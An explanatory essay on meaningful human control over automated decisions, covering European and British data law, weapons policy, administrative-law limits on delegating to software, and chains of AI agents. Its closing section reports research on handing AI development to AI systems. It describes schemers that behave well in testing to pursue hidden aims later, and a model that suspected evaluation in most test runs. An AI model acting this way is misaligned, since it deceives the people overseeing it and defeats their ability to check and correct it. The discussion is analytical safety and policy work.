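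*Meaningful human control over opaque machines* (Robbins, 2020) divides machine outputs into three types. When software analyses a photograph, "man", "black bag" and "inside" are descriptive outputs. "Bad" is a thin evaluative output, which gives a verdict but almost no information about the scene. "Suspicious" and "dangerous" are thick evaluative outputs, which mix description with a verdict. Robbins would allow machines to produce only descriptive outputs, for four reasons.

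One problem is that nobody can measure how well a machine makes value judgments. Anyone can check whether a man has a black bag, but there is no comparable fact to show whether he is "suspicious". Staff at a benefits agency can find out a year later whether claimants were unable to work, but if a system labelled claimants "undeserving", they could never find out whether its error rate was 2 per cent or 50.

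Robbins also holds that evaluating requires moral agency, which machines lack. A person who calls someone suspicious can be answerable for it. In the 2020 paper's example, residents of a white neighbourhood keep calling the police about a "suspicious" person only because that person is black. The person has to deal with the police and learns that they are unwelcome, and the residents who applied the label ought to answer for that harm.

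The third reason is that machines should not be able to change human values. A person might be called "suspicious" for being alone, wearing a ski mask, loitering and biting their fingernails. If a machine decides which of these features count, it also decides what people will treat as suspicious from then on. Robbins considers this a more serious loss of control than any single bad decision.

People assess an evaluation by the considerations behind it, and Robbins (2021) argues in *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism* that contemporary AI cannot provide them. Better explanation tools would not help much, according to Robbins, because people who already know which considerations justify a decision have little need for an opaque system that learns its own. Robbins proposes that the machine report "loitering" and "solitary", and that a person decide whether that adds up to "suspicious".

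The point about measurement is the strongest of the four because it undermines the Better Decision Argument where that argument matters most. Claiming that a system decides better than a person requires a standard of correctness. Bail has a standard for part of the decision, since defendants either appear in court or don't, but none for whether a 30 per cent risk of not appearing justifies jailing someone who hasn't been convicted. The same difficulty applies to human judges, so it isn't evidence that they evaluate well, but it does mean that nobody can justify replacing them by pointing to an error rate.

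The point about considerations is now less convincing, because language models can list the considerations for and against a claim, often more fully than a busy caseworker. The list may not reflect what produced the output, but that is a narrower objection than that there is no list at all, and it could weaken as the technology improves.

The larger difficulty is that descriptions are seldom free of values. "Loitering", one of Robbins's own descriptive labels, implies that the person has no good reason to be there, and an officer might react differently to "waiting". Even a factual report depends on someone's choice of which facts to include. Human evaluation can also be unfair. If one caseworker thinks it reasonable to decline back surgery and another doesn't, the warehouse worker's allowance depends on which caseworker handles the claim.

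The agency could reduce that unfairness by having people settle the value question once, in public, and letting the system apply the answer. Similarly, the definition in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) bars machines from making moral decisions but lets them carry out ones that people have made in advance. This works for cases the rule-makers foresaw. But in other cases a language model has to extend their values to a situation they never considered, and on Robbins's view a person should do that.

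### Public power and consent

People cannot switch to a different tax office or police force the way they can switch insurers. Democratic theory usually justifies this kind of power by a chain of authority. Voters elect a legislature, the legislature passes laws and appoints or oversees ministers, and ministers answer for their officials. An AI system may apply a rule that appears nowhere in this chain, such as a threshold it learned from old files or from a vendor's training. The state then uses its power over people in a way that no elected official chose.

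One answer is that voters can consent to automation. Many countries fine drivers on the evidence of speed cameras, and voters never approve individual caseworkers. If a legislature knowingly chooses an accurate system over less accurate officials, requiring officials to decide instead overrides the consent that the argument relies on. Some writers on advanced AI would go much further and let it make most high-stakes decisions.

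This answer works for speed cameras because the legislature knows it is authorising a fine for driving above a stated limit. It works less well for a system whose behaviour can change with the vendor's next update, because consent to one version does not obviously extend to the next. So the argument from consent gives a strong reason to have people make and change the rules, but a weaker reason to have them apply the rules in every case.

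### Article 22 and the credit score

European law has tried to set a general limit on automated decisions about people since the Data Protection Directive of 1995. The current version, which has applied since 2018, is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as health records.

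Article 22 is therefore closer to a default than to a rule that reserves decisions for people. A member state could pass a law that lets its benefits agency automate refusals of disability claims. Because these claims involve health data, the law would have to serve a substantial public interest, or the agency would need each claimant's explicit consent.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice partly closed a loophole in the word "solely", which seemed to let an organisation avoid the rule by having someone sign whatever the system produced. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving SCHUFA's score for how likely they were to repay. SCHUFA would explain its method only in general terms and said that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

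The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The judges worried that people would otherwise lack protection, because the bank could not explain how the score was produced and SCHUFA would not have to if it had made no decision. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person invokes it.

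The ruling brings the legal test close to Aghion and Tirole's concept of real authority, because the test depends on what controls the outcome, not on who signs. If a caseworker almost always follows the system, their signature may therefore not take a refusal outside Article 22. But the court gave no figure for "strongly", and SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, so it is still open to argument whether Article 22 covers an agency whose caseworkers overrule its own system one time in ten.

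The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, and then relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act confines the general restriction to significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion. Organisations can automate other significant decisions on most lawful grounds. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and lets ministers make regulations on what that means.

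Under the British rules, the kind of data used can matter more than the harm. The restriction applies if a system takes someone's asthma into account when refusing them help with their rent, but not if it refuses the same help on the basis of income alone, although the tenant is just as likely to lose their home.

The EU may loosen its own rule too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, to rewrite Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Liberties, a European civil liberties group, objects to the package over automated welfare decisions, among other things, and cites the Dutch welfare scandal.

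Negotiators reached a provisional deal on the package's AI provisions on 7 May, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The privacy provisions were further behind. Governments were working from the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) in February, and by 21 May they had another revised draft, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). The original Article 22 was therefore still in force that June.

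### Human control over the use of force

Governments have come closest to agreement on nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. The statement was political and had no means of verification, but it required little of either country. A state whose weapons can survive a first strike gains little by letting a machine launch them a few minutes sooner, and waiting leaves time to correct a mistake.

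The statement covers the decision but not the information behind it. In 2022, Britain, France and the United States had promised to keep people involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The wider wording matters for the same reason as the SCHUFA ruling, because a president with minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of an attack may rely very heavily on that warning.

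For conventional weapons, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023, requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention can meet this standard, although people often mistake the directive for a ban on autonomous weapons. Senior officials must normally review such a weapon before development and again before the armed forces field it. The directive exempts some systems from this review, including supervised ones that defend ships and bases against sudden attack.

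That exemption reflects the danger of reserving a decision for people when they have no time to make it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Human Control Principle*, a collection of researchers' views, Roman Yampolskiy says that people are too slow to respond to ultrafast events. A sailor who had to approve every shot at a volley of incoming missiles might lose the ship. For these defensive systems, human judgement has to come earlier, when a commander decides where and when to switch them on.

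Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus. Much of the dispute is about what kind of human control to require. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes a meeting in early 2026 at which one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that did not allow "meaningful human control" or context-appropriate human judgement and control. Others complained that the draft no longer included agreed language on predictability, reliability and traceability. According to a United Nations transcript, the expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, having agreed on elements of an instrument but not on whether it would be binding.

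The convention's review conference also left that open. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 21 November the 128 member states failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia said existing law already covers these weapons. The experts now have until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to one.

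The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. On 3 December its law and policy blog published *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), which calls for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban would be easier to state than "meaningful human control", but it would leave hard cases, such as a weapon that targets only vehicles but can still kill everyone inside a bus.

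### Subject, stakes or discretion

The nuclear statement reserves a decision for people because of its subject. Article 22 is based mostly on the stakes, since it applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Robbins's theory is based on discretion, meaning how much evaluation a decision requires. German administrative law similarly allows full automation only where an official has no discretion. The table applies a simple version of each approach to five decisions and shows who would have to make them.

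| Decision | By subject (welfare, justice and force) | By stakes (grave or irreversible harm) | By discretion (a value judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising every allowance in line with inflation | Person | System | System |
| Stopping payments after a match with a death record | Person | Person | System |
| Shooting down a missile that is about to hit a ship | Person | Person | System |
| Choosing which job applicants deserve an interview | System | System | Person |
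| Refusing an allowance because the claimant "unreasonably" declined surgery | Person | Person | Person |

A rule that reserves decisions for people based on subject matter is easy to understand and hard to evade, but it is both too broad and too narrow. It would require officials to approve thousands of inflation increases by hand, yet it would not cover a private employer's choices at all.

Reserving high-stakes decisions for humans comes closer to what people care about. But it would require a person to approve each shot at an incoming missile, and the delay could kill the people the shot was meant to protect. It also misses harm that builds up over many decisions. Losing one interview is rarely grave, but an applicant whom 20 firms reject because they use similar models may be shut out of work.

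Discretion is a better criterion in the missile case, because the system applies a judgement that a commander has already made. It fails when a decision is simple but a mistake would be disastrous. Matching a name to a death record requires no value judgement, but a false match can stop a living person's payments and leave them without money for food. Someone still needs to check the facts before the payments stop.

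The line based on discretion is also the easiest of these to get around. An agency that wants to automate refusals could remove the discretion by replacing "unreasonably declined surgery" with "declined surgery". People would have made the new rule, and it would be clear, but under it the agency would also refuse a claimant who declined because the operation was likely to kill them.

An agency could combine the approaches. The system could grant claims on its own, since the agency can stop a mistaken payment later. Someone would confirm the facts before the agency stopped a payment, and an official would decide any refusal that depended on a word like "reasonable". That would protect claimants from some of the worst mistakes, but those whose cases needed an official would wait longer, including some who were entitled to the money.

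## Who has the power to delegate a decision

Even if no rule reserves a decision for a human, an agency may lack the power to delegate it to an AI system. Public bodies have only the powers that the law gives them, and a statute usually gives a power to a particular office-holder, such as a minister or an agency's chief executive. Common-law courts presume that someone who holds a delegated power may not delegate it further. Without that presumption, the person the legislature chose to make a decision could pass the job to anyone.

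In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), a group of London dock workers challenged their suspensions in a dispute over unloading sugar. The law let the national board delegate discipline to local boards, but the London board left it to the port manager, who suspended the men. The Court of Appeal held that the suspensions had no legal effect because the local board could not sub-delegate, or pass on a power that had been delegated to it. The workers did not have to show that the manager had judged the dispute badly. In the same way, an AI system's accuracy would not make its decisions valid if the agency had no power to let it decide.

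### When an official's act counts as the minister's

During the Second World War, the British government requisitioned a food factory owned by a company called Carltona. A senior official made the decision, and the company argued that the Commissioners of Works, who held the power, had never considered the matter. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal rejected this argument. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers had far too many functions to perform themselves, so Parliament must have expected officials to act for them. The official's decision counted as the minister's own, and the minister had to answer for it to Parliament.

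Under the Carltona principle, an official's act on behalf of a minister is legally the minister's own act, so the minister has not delegated anything. If the principle also covered AI systems, a government department could automate its decisions without new legislation.

Part of Lord Greene's reasoning applies well to machines. A minister cannot personally decide 100,000 disability claims, just as a wartime minister could not personally handle every requisition, and can answer to Parliament for bad software as well as for a bad official. But an official can notice that a case is unusual and refer it to someone more senior, and has legal duties of their own. The principle also depends on what Parliament must have expected when it granted the power, and few legislators before the last decade can have expected a machine to assess a claimant's medical notes.

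In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to British government lawyers, UK Supreme Court justice Sales (2025) warned against assuming that the principle, or a statutory power to delegate to another person, extends to an automated system. Officials should therefore first ask whether they have the legal power to make decisions this way. The question is serious when the system decides alone or under a supervisor who takes no part in individual cases, and matters less when a person actively decides with AI as an aid.

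Under a second rule, an official with discretion over a decision may adopt a policy for making it, but must remain willing to listen to someone who argues for an exception. Lawyers call a refusal to listen "fettering" the discretion. Sales suggests that this rule may make it unlawful to automate a discretionary decision without oversight from the official who holds the power, and that AI may have to be limited to tasks such as flagging cases for closer attention.

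Asking a caseworker to sign each refusal does not necessarily solve the problem, because English courts have found improper delegation where a minister merely rubber-stamped someone else's advice. According to Sales, an agency could defend its use of AI if the human decision-maker had considered all the relevant data, had the authority and competence to change the result, and exercised more than token oversight. A caseworker who confirmed four hundred refusals in an afternoon would probably fail that test. However, courts increasingly value consistent policies, and a system can apply a published policy more consistently than a large staff can. An agency that let the system handle ordinary cases and sent every request for an exception to an official would have a much better defence.

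### The tax letter that was not a decision

Australian judges had to consider what counts as a decision in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Mr Pintarich owed tax and a large amount of interest, and had asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An official typed some details into a computer template, which produced a letter offering to accept a lump sum of about 839,000 Australian dollars, including the interest. The official did not read the letter before it went out. Mr Pintarich paid on time, but the tax office later told him that he still owed interest because the letter had been a mistake.

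Mr Pintarich argued that the letter recorded a decision to cancel the rest of the interest. Two of the three judges on the Full Federal Court disagreed, holding that a decision normally needs a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but the official had never concluded that the tax office should cancel the rest of the interest, so there was no decision for Mr Pintarich to rely on.

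Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal meaning of a decision had to change with the way governments make decisions, which may involve no human mental process. He also thought people need to be able to act on what the government tells them, so an agency should not be able to disown a letter that any reasonable reader would take for a decision by saying that its official had not meant it as one.

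Suppose an AI system refuses the warehouse worker's disability claim and no official ever considers it. On the majority's approach, the refusal might not be a decision. The worker could ask a court to order the agency to decide the claim, but might have nothing to take to a tribunal that hears appeals only against decisions. If the system had granted the claim instead, the agency might later argue that nobody had decided to grant it.

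The majority regarded the facts as unusual, and a court could distinguish an unread letter from a system that an agency deliberately set up to decide claims. Justice Kerr's approach also has a drawback, since it could bind a tax office to a typing error that wrote off a million dollars.

The mental process could also take place earlier, when an official approves the rule a system will apply. An official who approves the rule "grant the allowance if three doctors agree" has reached a conclusion about every claim that fits it. This reasoning works for conventional software, which applies rules that someone wrote. It is harder to apply to a language model that weighs sixty pages of conflicting notes on a claim, because the person who approved the model reached no conclusion about such claims. The majority's test may therefore be easiest to satisfy for the simplest systems.

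### Deeming clauses

Australia's Parliament addressed this problem before it reached the courts. Since 2001, section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act has allowed the head of the department to arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and has treated each program's decision as the department head's own. Lawyers call this a deeming clause, because it treats something as true whether or not it is. Under this clause, the warehouse worker would have a named official to appeal against, even though that official had never heard of the claim.

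A review described in the Australian Government's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) found 46 instances of primary legislation that authorise automated decisions, in areas including migration, biosecurity and aged care. Parliament added them one at a time, and they differ widely. Some only grant the authority, while more recent ones tend to include safeguards. After the failure of Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, a royal commission criticised this piecemeal approach and called for a consistent framework.

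A deeming clause, which treats a program's decision as the official's, settles who has formal authority over the decision but does nothing to make it a good one. Where a statute requires the official to be "satisfied" of something, treating the program's refusal as the official's does not obviously meet that requirement.

The age of the clauses is another difficulty. Most automated decisions in the Australian government come from fairly simple rule-based systems, such as one that calculates a payment from a formula in the legislation, and Parliament presumably had these in mind in 2001. But a language model is also a computer program, so the clauses, read literally, could cover a model that decides whether a claimant's account of their pain is believable. Sales notes that British courts treat a statute as "always speaking", which lets its words apply to later technology. A court would still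 have to ask whether the legislature wanted calculations done consistently or wanted someone to judge what was fair.

### Germany's limits on full automation

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, is more restrictive. It lets an authority issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits this and the authority has no discretion or margin of assessment. An authority has discretion (*Ermessen*) when it can choose what to do once the legal conditions are met, such as whether to close an unsafe restaurant or only warn its owner. It has a margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*) when it has some freedom in judging whether a condition is met, as examiners do when they mark an essay. Courts review such judgments only lightly.

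The difficulty in *Pintarich* doesn't arise under the section, because an authority can issue a valid administrative act with no official involved in the individual case. But it isn't a general permission, so an agency also needs a specific legal provision, such as the one for registering cars online.

Section 35a's exclusion of discretion is also narrower than an English-speaking reader might expect. German courts treat many vague legal terms as having one correct application in each case, and they can fully review whether the authority got it right. A word like "reasonable" therefore does not necessarily give the authority a margin of assessment, so section 35a may allow a system to apply it. A later statute can also make an exception, because section 35a is ordinary legislation.

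Social benefits have a different rule. Section 31a of the tenth book of Germany's Social Code allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to deal with the individual case, and it does not exclude discretionary decisions. The authority must also consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated process would miss. If the warehouse worker claimed in Germany, the agency would therefore probably have more freedom to automate the decision than section 35a suggests, but a person or a system would have to notice if the case needed an official.

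### Automating discretion in Australia's disability scheme

A 2026 Australian bill went further than the country's earlier deeming clauses. It was meant to control the costs of the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. It would also let the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme arrange for computer programs to take "administrative action", expressly including exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. The program's action would count for all purposes as the chief executive's.

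"Forming a state of mind" can involve something as simple as checking a date. The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) gives the example of a rule that the agency may pay a claim only if the chief executive is satisfied that it meets certain requirements, including a deadline. Being satisfied is legally a state of mind, even about a deadline. The agency processes more than 660,000 payment claims a day, so no chief executive could be satisfied about each one in person. The bill's wording therefore fills the gap that an ordinary deeming clause leaves.

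The bill also restricted how a program could exercise a discretion. The chief executive would first have to publish a "standard operating procedure" listing circumstances and the result, such as approval or refusal, that must always follow from each. Any other case would go to a person. The Parliament of Australia's memorandum gives the example of a routine claim for an inexpensive piece of equipment that is on an approved list and fits the person's existing plan. The program could approve this claim because people have already turned the judgement into rules.

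The bill's opponents objected mainly to how broad the power was. In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission from the University of Technology Sydney, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) wrote that, as far as they knew, no earlier Australian law had explicitly allowed discretionary decisions to be automated. The bill listed four provisions for automation, mostly about payments, but the minister could add almost any other provision of the scheme. Parliament could reject the minister's additions but not the chief executive's operating procedures. The submission recommended banning the automation of discretionary decisions except where the result clearly benefits the person affected.

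Brennan and colleagues also objected that only the chief executive could replace a program's decision with a better one. Ordinary staff could not correct mistakes they spotted, and the chief executive did not have to consider every request. Santow and Sacher wrote in an opinion piece published by UTS (2026) that the bill removed the usual internal review of automated decisions. The Parliament of Australia memorandum contradicts this, describing the replacement power as separate from review and stating that existing rights of review remain. Its account is more convincing, because a decision that counts for all purposes as the chief executive's should carry the same rights of appeal as one the chief executive made personally.

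The critics have a better case about the limits on discretion. The circumstances in an operating procedure must be objective enough for a computer program to establish whether they exist. With the software of 2001, this requirement would have excluded almost everything except dates, amounts and entries on a list. A language model will answer nearly any question, including whether a claimant declined surgery unreasonably. The test still requires the circumstances to be objective, so a model's ability to produce an answer should not be enough. But the chief executive must be satisfied that they are objective, and an optimistic one could apply the test loosely.

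The bill also imposes two duties whose breach does not by itself invalidate a decision. The chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that a program does only what the chief executive could validly do. Notices that the law already requires must also tell people that a program took the action. The Parliament of Australia memorandum defends keeping these decisions valid as a way to protect thousands of daily payments from legal doubt, which is reasonable for payments. It is less reassuring for someone whose claim was refused by an inadequately tested program, although they can still ask for a review on other grounds.

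The government changed little in response to the criticism of automation. The Australian Government's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes a July amendment that requires the chief executive to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. People could read the procedure in a week but would have little time to get it changed. The Australian Government's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists the final amendments, made in August, on matters such as fraud and debt recovery, but none on automation.

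Parliament passed the bill on 19 August, and the Governor-General signed it the next day, according to the NDIS website (2026). Under the timetable in the revised memorandum, the automation provisions took effect a week later. On 7 September the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, as summarised in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). Her bill would regulate automation that other laws authorise, so it could restrict the new NDIS power without repealing it.

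The NDIS legislation also shows how a parliament can openly permit sub-delegation. The minister sets maximum prices for disability support and may do this by referring to documents on the agency's website, including any later changes to them. The agency could then change the legal maximum by editing a spreadsheet. The bill expressly authorises this in case it amounts to sub-delegating the minister's power. A similar clause could cover an AI system that updates the rules another system applies, but a legislature would have to choose to allow this.

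### What American agencies can teach

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on the United States' long experience of delegating power to government agencies, and offers five lessons for letting AI systems help govern AI. Congress knows less about the environment or finance than the agencies that regulate them, and an agency may pursue aims that Congress never intended. People who delegate to an AI system face the same two problems.

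Caputo's most general lesson is that lawmakers can trade off an agency's competence against the risk that it will choose its own goals. More interference reduces that risk, but too much wastes the agency's expertise. American courts are still changing this balance. In 2024, the Supreme Court stopped requiring judges to defer to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear statutes.

He also argues that delegation should have a specific and limited purpose. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must speak especially clearly when it delegates a major question. By analogy, people might let an AI system work out the details of a safety threshold but keep the final decision on it. They might also refuse to delegate some matters at all.

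The lesson about procedure is probably the most useful. A judge who can't tell whether a limit on a chemical is correct can still check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its real reasons, rather than better ones it came up with after someone sued. Caputo would require AI systems to give reasons and follow set procedures too. He also thinks people affected by a rule should be able to comment before it takes effect, because they often know things the experts don't. His last lesson is that relying on someone more expert is not always a mistake, since Congress could not do all its agencies' work without becoming a different kind of institution.

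Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law does not fit many of the problems of governing AI. He compares an AI system to an agency that receives its power from Congress, but if an agency hands that power to an AI system, the closer comparison is sub-delegation, for which American law has a separate rule. In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court held that an agency may normally delegate to its own subordinates, but may not delegate to outsiders unless Congress has authorised it. An AI system is hard to place in either group because it works under the agency's instructions, as a subordinate does, but an outside company may have trained it and may be able to change how it behaves.

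The "intelligible principle" requirement is also a weak limit to copy. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking such a principle in only two cases, both in 1935, and has since accepted instructions as vague as to regulate "in the public interest". Congress can be vague partly because it has other ways to control an agency. It can cut the budget, question the agency's leaders in public and rewrite the statute, and many officials care about their careers and reputations. These pressures can affect an AI system only through the people who run it, and only if those people can find out what it has done and change it.

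Requiring reasons also has a different effect when a machine gives them. An agency that has to explain itself to a court may investigate more carefully from the start because it wants to win, but a language model can easily write a persuasive explanation for almost any result. Caputo hopes that researchers will be able to inspect a model's internal workings and written reasoning, which could provide a better guarantee than human officials do. This would be an advantage only if what the researchers can see is what actually produced the decision.

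Judicial review is also slow. A challenge to an American regulation can take years, which is tolerable when an agency makes a few dozen major rules. Courts could not review thousands of AI decisions a day this way, but they could review the rules and tests that govern a system. Caputo's lessons therefore seem better suited to the decision to set up a system than to each decision it makes.

### Contracts made by software

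Private principals have much more freedom. A shop owner doesn't need a statute to let a program reorder stock, because the owner is using their own power to make contracts. The owner can usually delegate as much of that power as they like, and the main legal question is whether the resulting contract binds them.

In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no legal force in a country until that country enacts it. Under the model law, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed what an automated system did. If the parties have agreed how to attribute the system's actions, their agreement applies. If they haven't, the model law attributes an action to the person who used the system for that purpose. The system is never a party to the contract or an agent in the legal sense.

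The model law also covers unexpected orders. If the shop's program orders 10,000 umbrellas instead of 100, the order still counts as the shop's. But the supplier may not rely on it if the shop could not reasonably have expected the order and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the shop did not expect it. A supplier who has sold this small shop 100 umbrellas a month for years should probably ask before shipping 10,000, while a new supplier might have no reason to question the order.

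In 2017 a fault on Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, led trading programs to exchange one currency for another at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2, the trader that had gained from them, sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because of a mistake that B2C2 must have known about. The programs themselves could not know about a mistake, so in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) Singapore's Court of Appeal examined what B2C2's programmer had known or believed. The court found that he had not written the software to exploit anyone's mistake, and B2C2 won.

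The Singapore court looked to the programmer for the relevant state of mind, whereas the majority in *Pintarich* did not look to the official who used the template. The Singapore approach works for trading software that follows fixed instructions. It would be harder to apply if an AI agent detected and exploited the other side's mistake on its own, because its programmer might not have intended it to.

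An internal limit does not necessarily protect a user either. If a company forbids its agent to spend more than 10,000 but the seller has no way of knowing this, a purchase for 12,000 may still bind the company. The law has long treated human agents similarly. A company that makes an employee look authorised to buy something generally can't avoid the contract by revealing a private instruction afterwards. How the company and the software's developer then share the loss is a separate matter.

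### When agents delegate to other agents

AI agents increasingly divide up a job and give parts of it to other agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a framework for this practice. It defines delegation to include transferring authority, responsibility and accountability, making roles and boundaries clear, and establishing trust between the parties, as well as splitting up the task. The definition covers people who delegate to AI agents, agents that delegate to each other, and agents that give work to people.

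One AI agent can pass practical authority to another by giving it a password, a budget or access to a file. It can't pass on legal accountability, because AI systems lack legal personality. A log can still help people find an error by recording that agent C made a purchase on instructions from agent B.

Tomašev and colleagues are concerned about longer chains of delegation. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on human organisations, where it means the range of instructions a person will carry out without question. Current AI systems generally comply with a request unless it breaks a clear rule. If agent A slightly misunderstands its user and passes the task to B, which passes it to C, then B and C may carry out their instructions correctly and still produce something the user never wanted. The researchers recommend that agents stop and query an ambiguous request even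 when it appears safe. They also recommend stricter controls on irreversible actions, such as sending an email or deleting a database.

Checking each agent's authority separately is not enough. For example, suppose a company gives a purchasing agent a spending limit of 10,000, and the agent divides the work between two sub-agents with limits of 6,000 each. Both sub-agents pass a check that no agent has more authority than the one above it, but together they can spend 12,000.

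The excess grows if the sub-agents do the same. When every agent gives two others 60 per cent of its own limit, the combined limit rises by a fifth at each level:

| Level | Agents at this level | Limit for each | Combined limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 3,600 | 14,400 |
| 3 | 8 | 2,160 | 17,280 |
| 5 | 32 | 778 | 24,883 |

By the fifth level, each agent can spend less than 800, but together they can spend almost two and a half times what the company authorised. Someone who looked only for large purchases would miss this.

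The simplest remedy is to require that the limits an agent hands out, plus anything it spends itself, add up to no more than its own limit. The purchasing agent could give its two sub-agents 5,000 each. This is safe but can be wasteful. If one needs 7,000 and the other only 1,000, the first would have to stop at 5,000 and ask for more, even though the total of 8,000 is within the purchasing agent's limit.

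A shared budget avoids this problem. Each sub-agent may draw on the same 10,000, and a central record deducts every purchase. The record must reserve the money before a sub-agent buys anything. Otherwise, both sub-agents might check the balance at the same moment, see 10,000 and spend 6,000 each. The company must also be able to cancel every sub-agent's access when it withdraws the first agent's authority, or a forgotten sub-agent could keep buying.

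Powers that aren't sums of money can also be dangerous in combination. At the benefits agency, one sub-agent might be allowed to change a claimant's bank details and another to release payments. Neither can steal anything alone, which is why organisations often give such tasks to different people. But if both sub-agents follow instructions from the same agent, that agent can use both powers, so dividing the work no longer prevents theft.

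An agent that chooses its own helpers also raises the problem in *Barnard* again for a public body. Under the NDIS legislation, only the chief executive can arrange for a program to take administrative action, and must do so in writing. If that program passed a claim to another company's model and adopted the answer, a claimant could argue that the chief executive had never authorised the second model to decide claims. The agency would have a good reply if the written arrangement named the second model, or if that model had only supplied information, but a weaker one if the first program had chosen the model itself.

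## Handing AI development and strategy to AI systems

Some AI safety researchers expect a far larger delegation than one company letting its purchasing agent choose its own helpers. AI systems would build their own successors, manage the dangers that powerful AI creates and make the strategic choices along the way. This would combine a decision handoff with a trust handoff and could affect everyone.

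*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains why a developer might hand AI development and strategy to AI systems. As AI systems improve, a company that insists on having people make every decision falls behind its rivals. Beyond some level of ability, people can also no longer restrain a system that turns against them. Greenblatt would much prefer to gain more time for safety research, and warns that a rushed handover carries huge risks. But Greenblatt thinks a company that cannot gain time probably has no better strategy.

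### Three conditions for a successful handover

First, the systems must have no hidden hostile aims. Researchers call a system with such aims a schemer if it behaves well during testing so that it can pursue them later. Greenblatt mostly assumes that developers have separately solved this problem and others that could make tests misleading, such as a system behaving differently because it has noticed the test. That is a large assumption, given that when Britain's AI Security Institute evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model suspected in 85 per cent of runs that it was being examined (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

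The systems also need good judgement on work that nobody can check. A company can easily find out whether a program runs, but not whether a safety method that works today will still work on a much more capable system, or whether to spend the next month on safety or on staying ahead of a rival. It has to train and test its systems mostly on work that people can check, and hope that good performance carries over to the rest.

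Greenblatt's target is for AI systems to match the judgement of the top human experts and sustain that level through the equivalent of decades of human work. Those experts disagree strongly about what to do, but Greenblatt guesses that their level of judgement is still good enough, because the systems could test many of the disputed claims and follow several strategies at once.

Finally, the systems must remain corrigible, which means that they let people correct them or shut them down. Greenblatt wants them to answer to some group of people, or to an institution that people ultimately run, such as part of the US government. People would also keep the decisions that depend most on values, such as how to govern Earth in the long run. By the time people made those decisions, however, AI systems would have shaped much of the situation.

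Meeting these conditions would make a handover likely to go well, but Greenblatt does not treat them as strict requirements. In a comment on *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Greenblatt says it could well be right to give up control while there is still a serious chance that the systems are scheming, because the alternatives may be worse. A company under enough pressure might go ahead without meeting the conditions.

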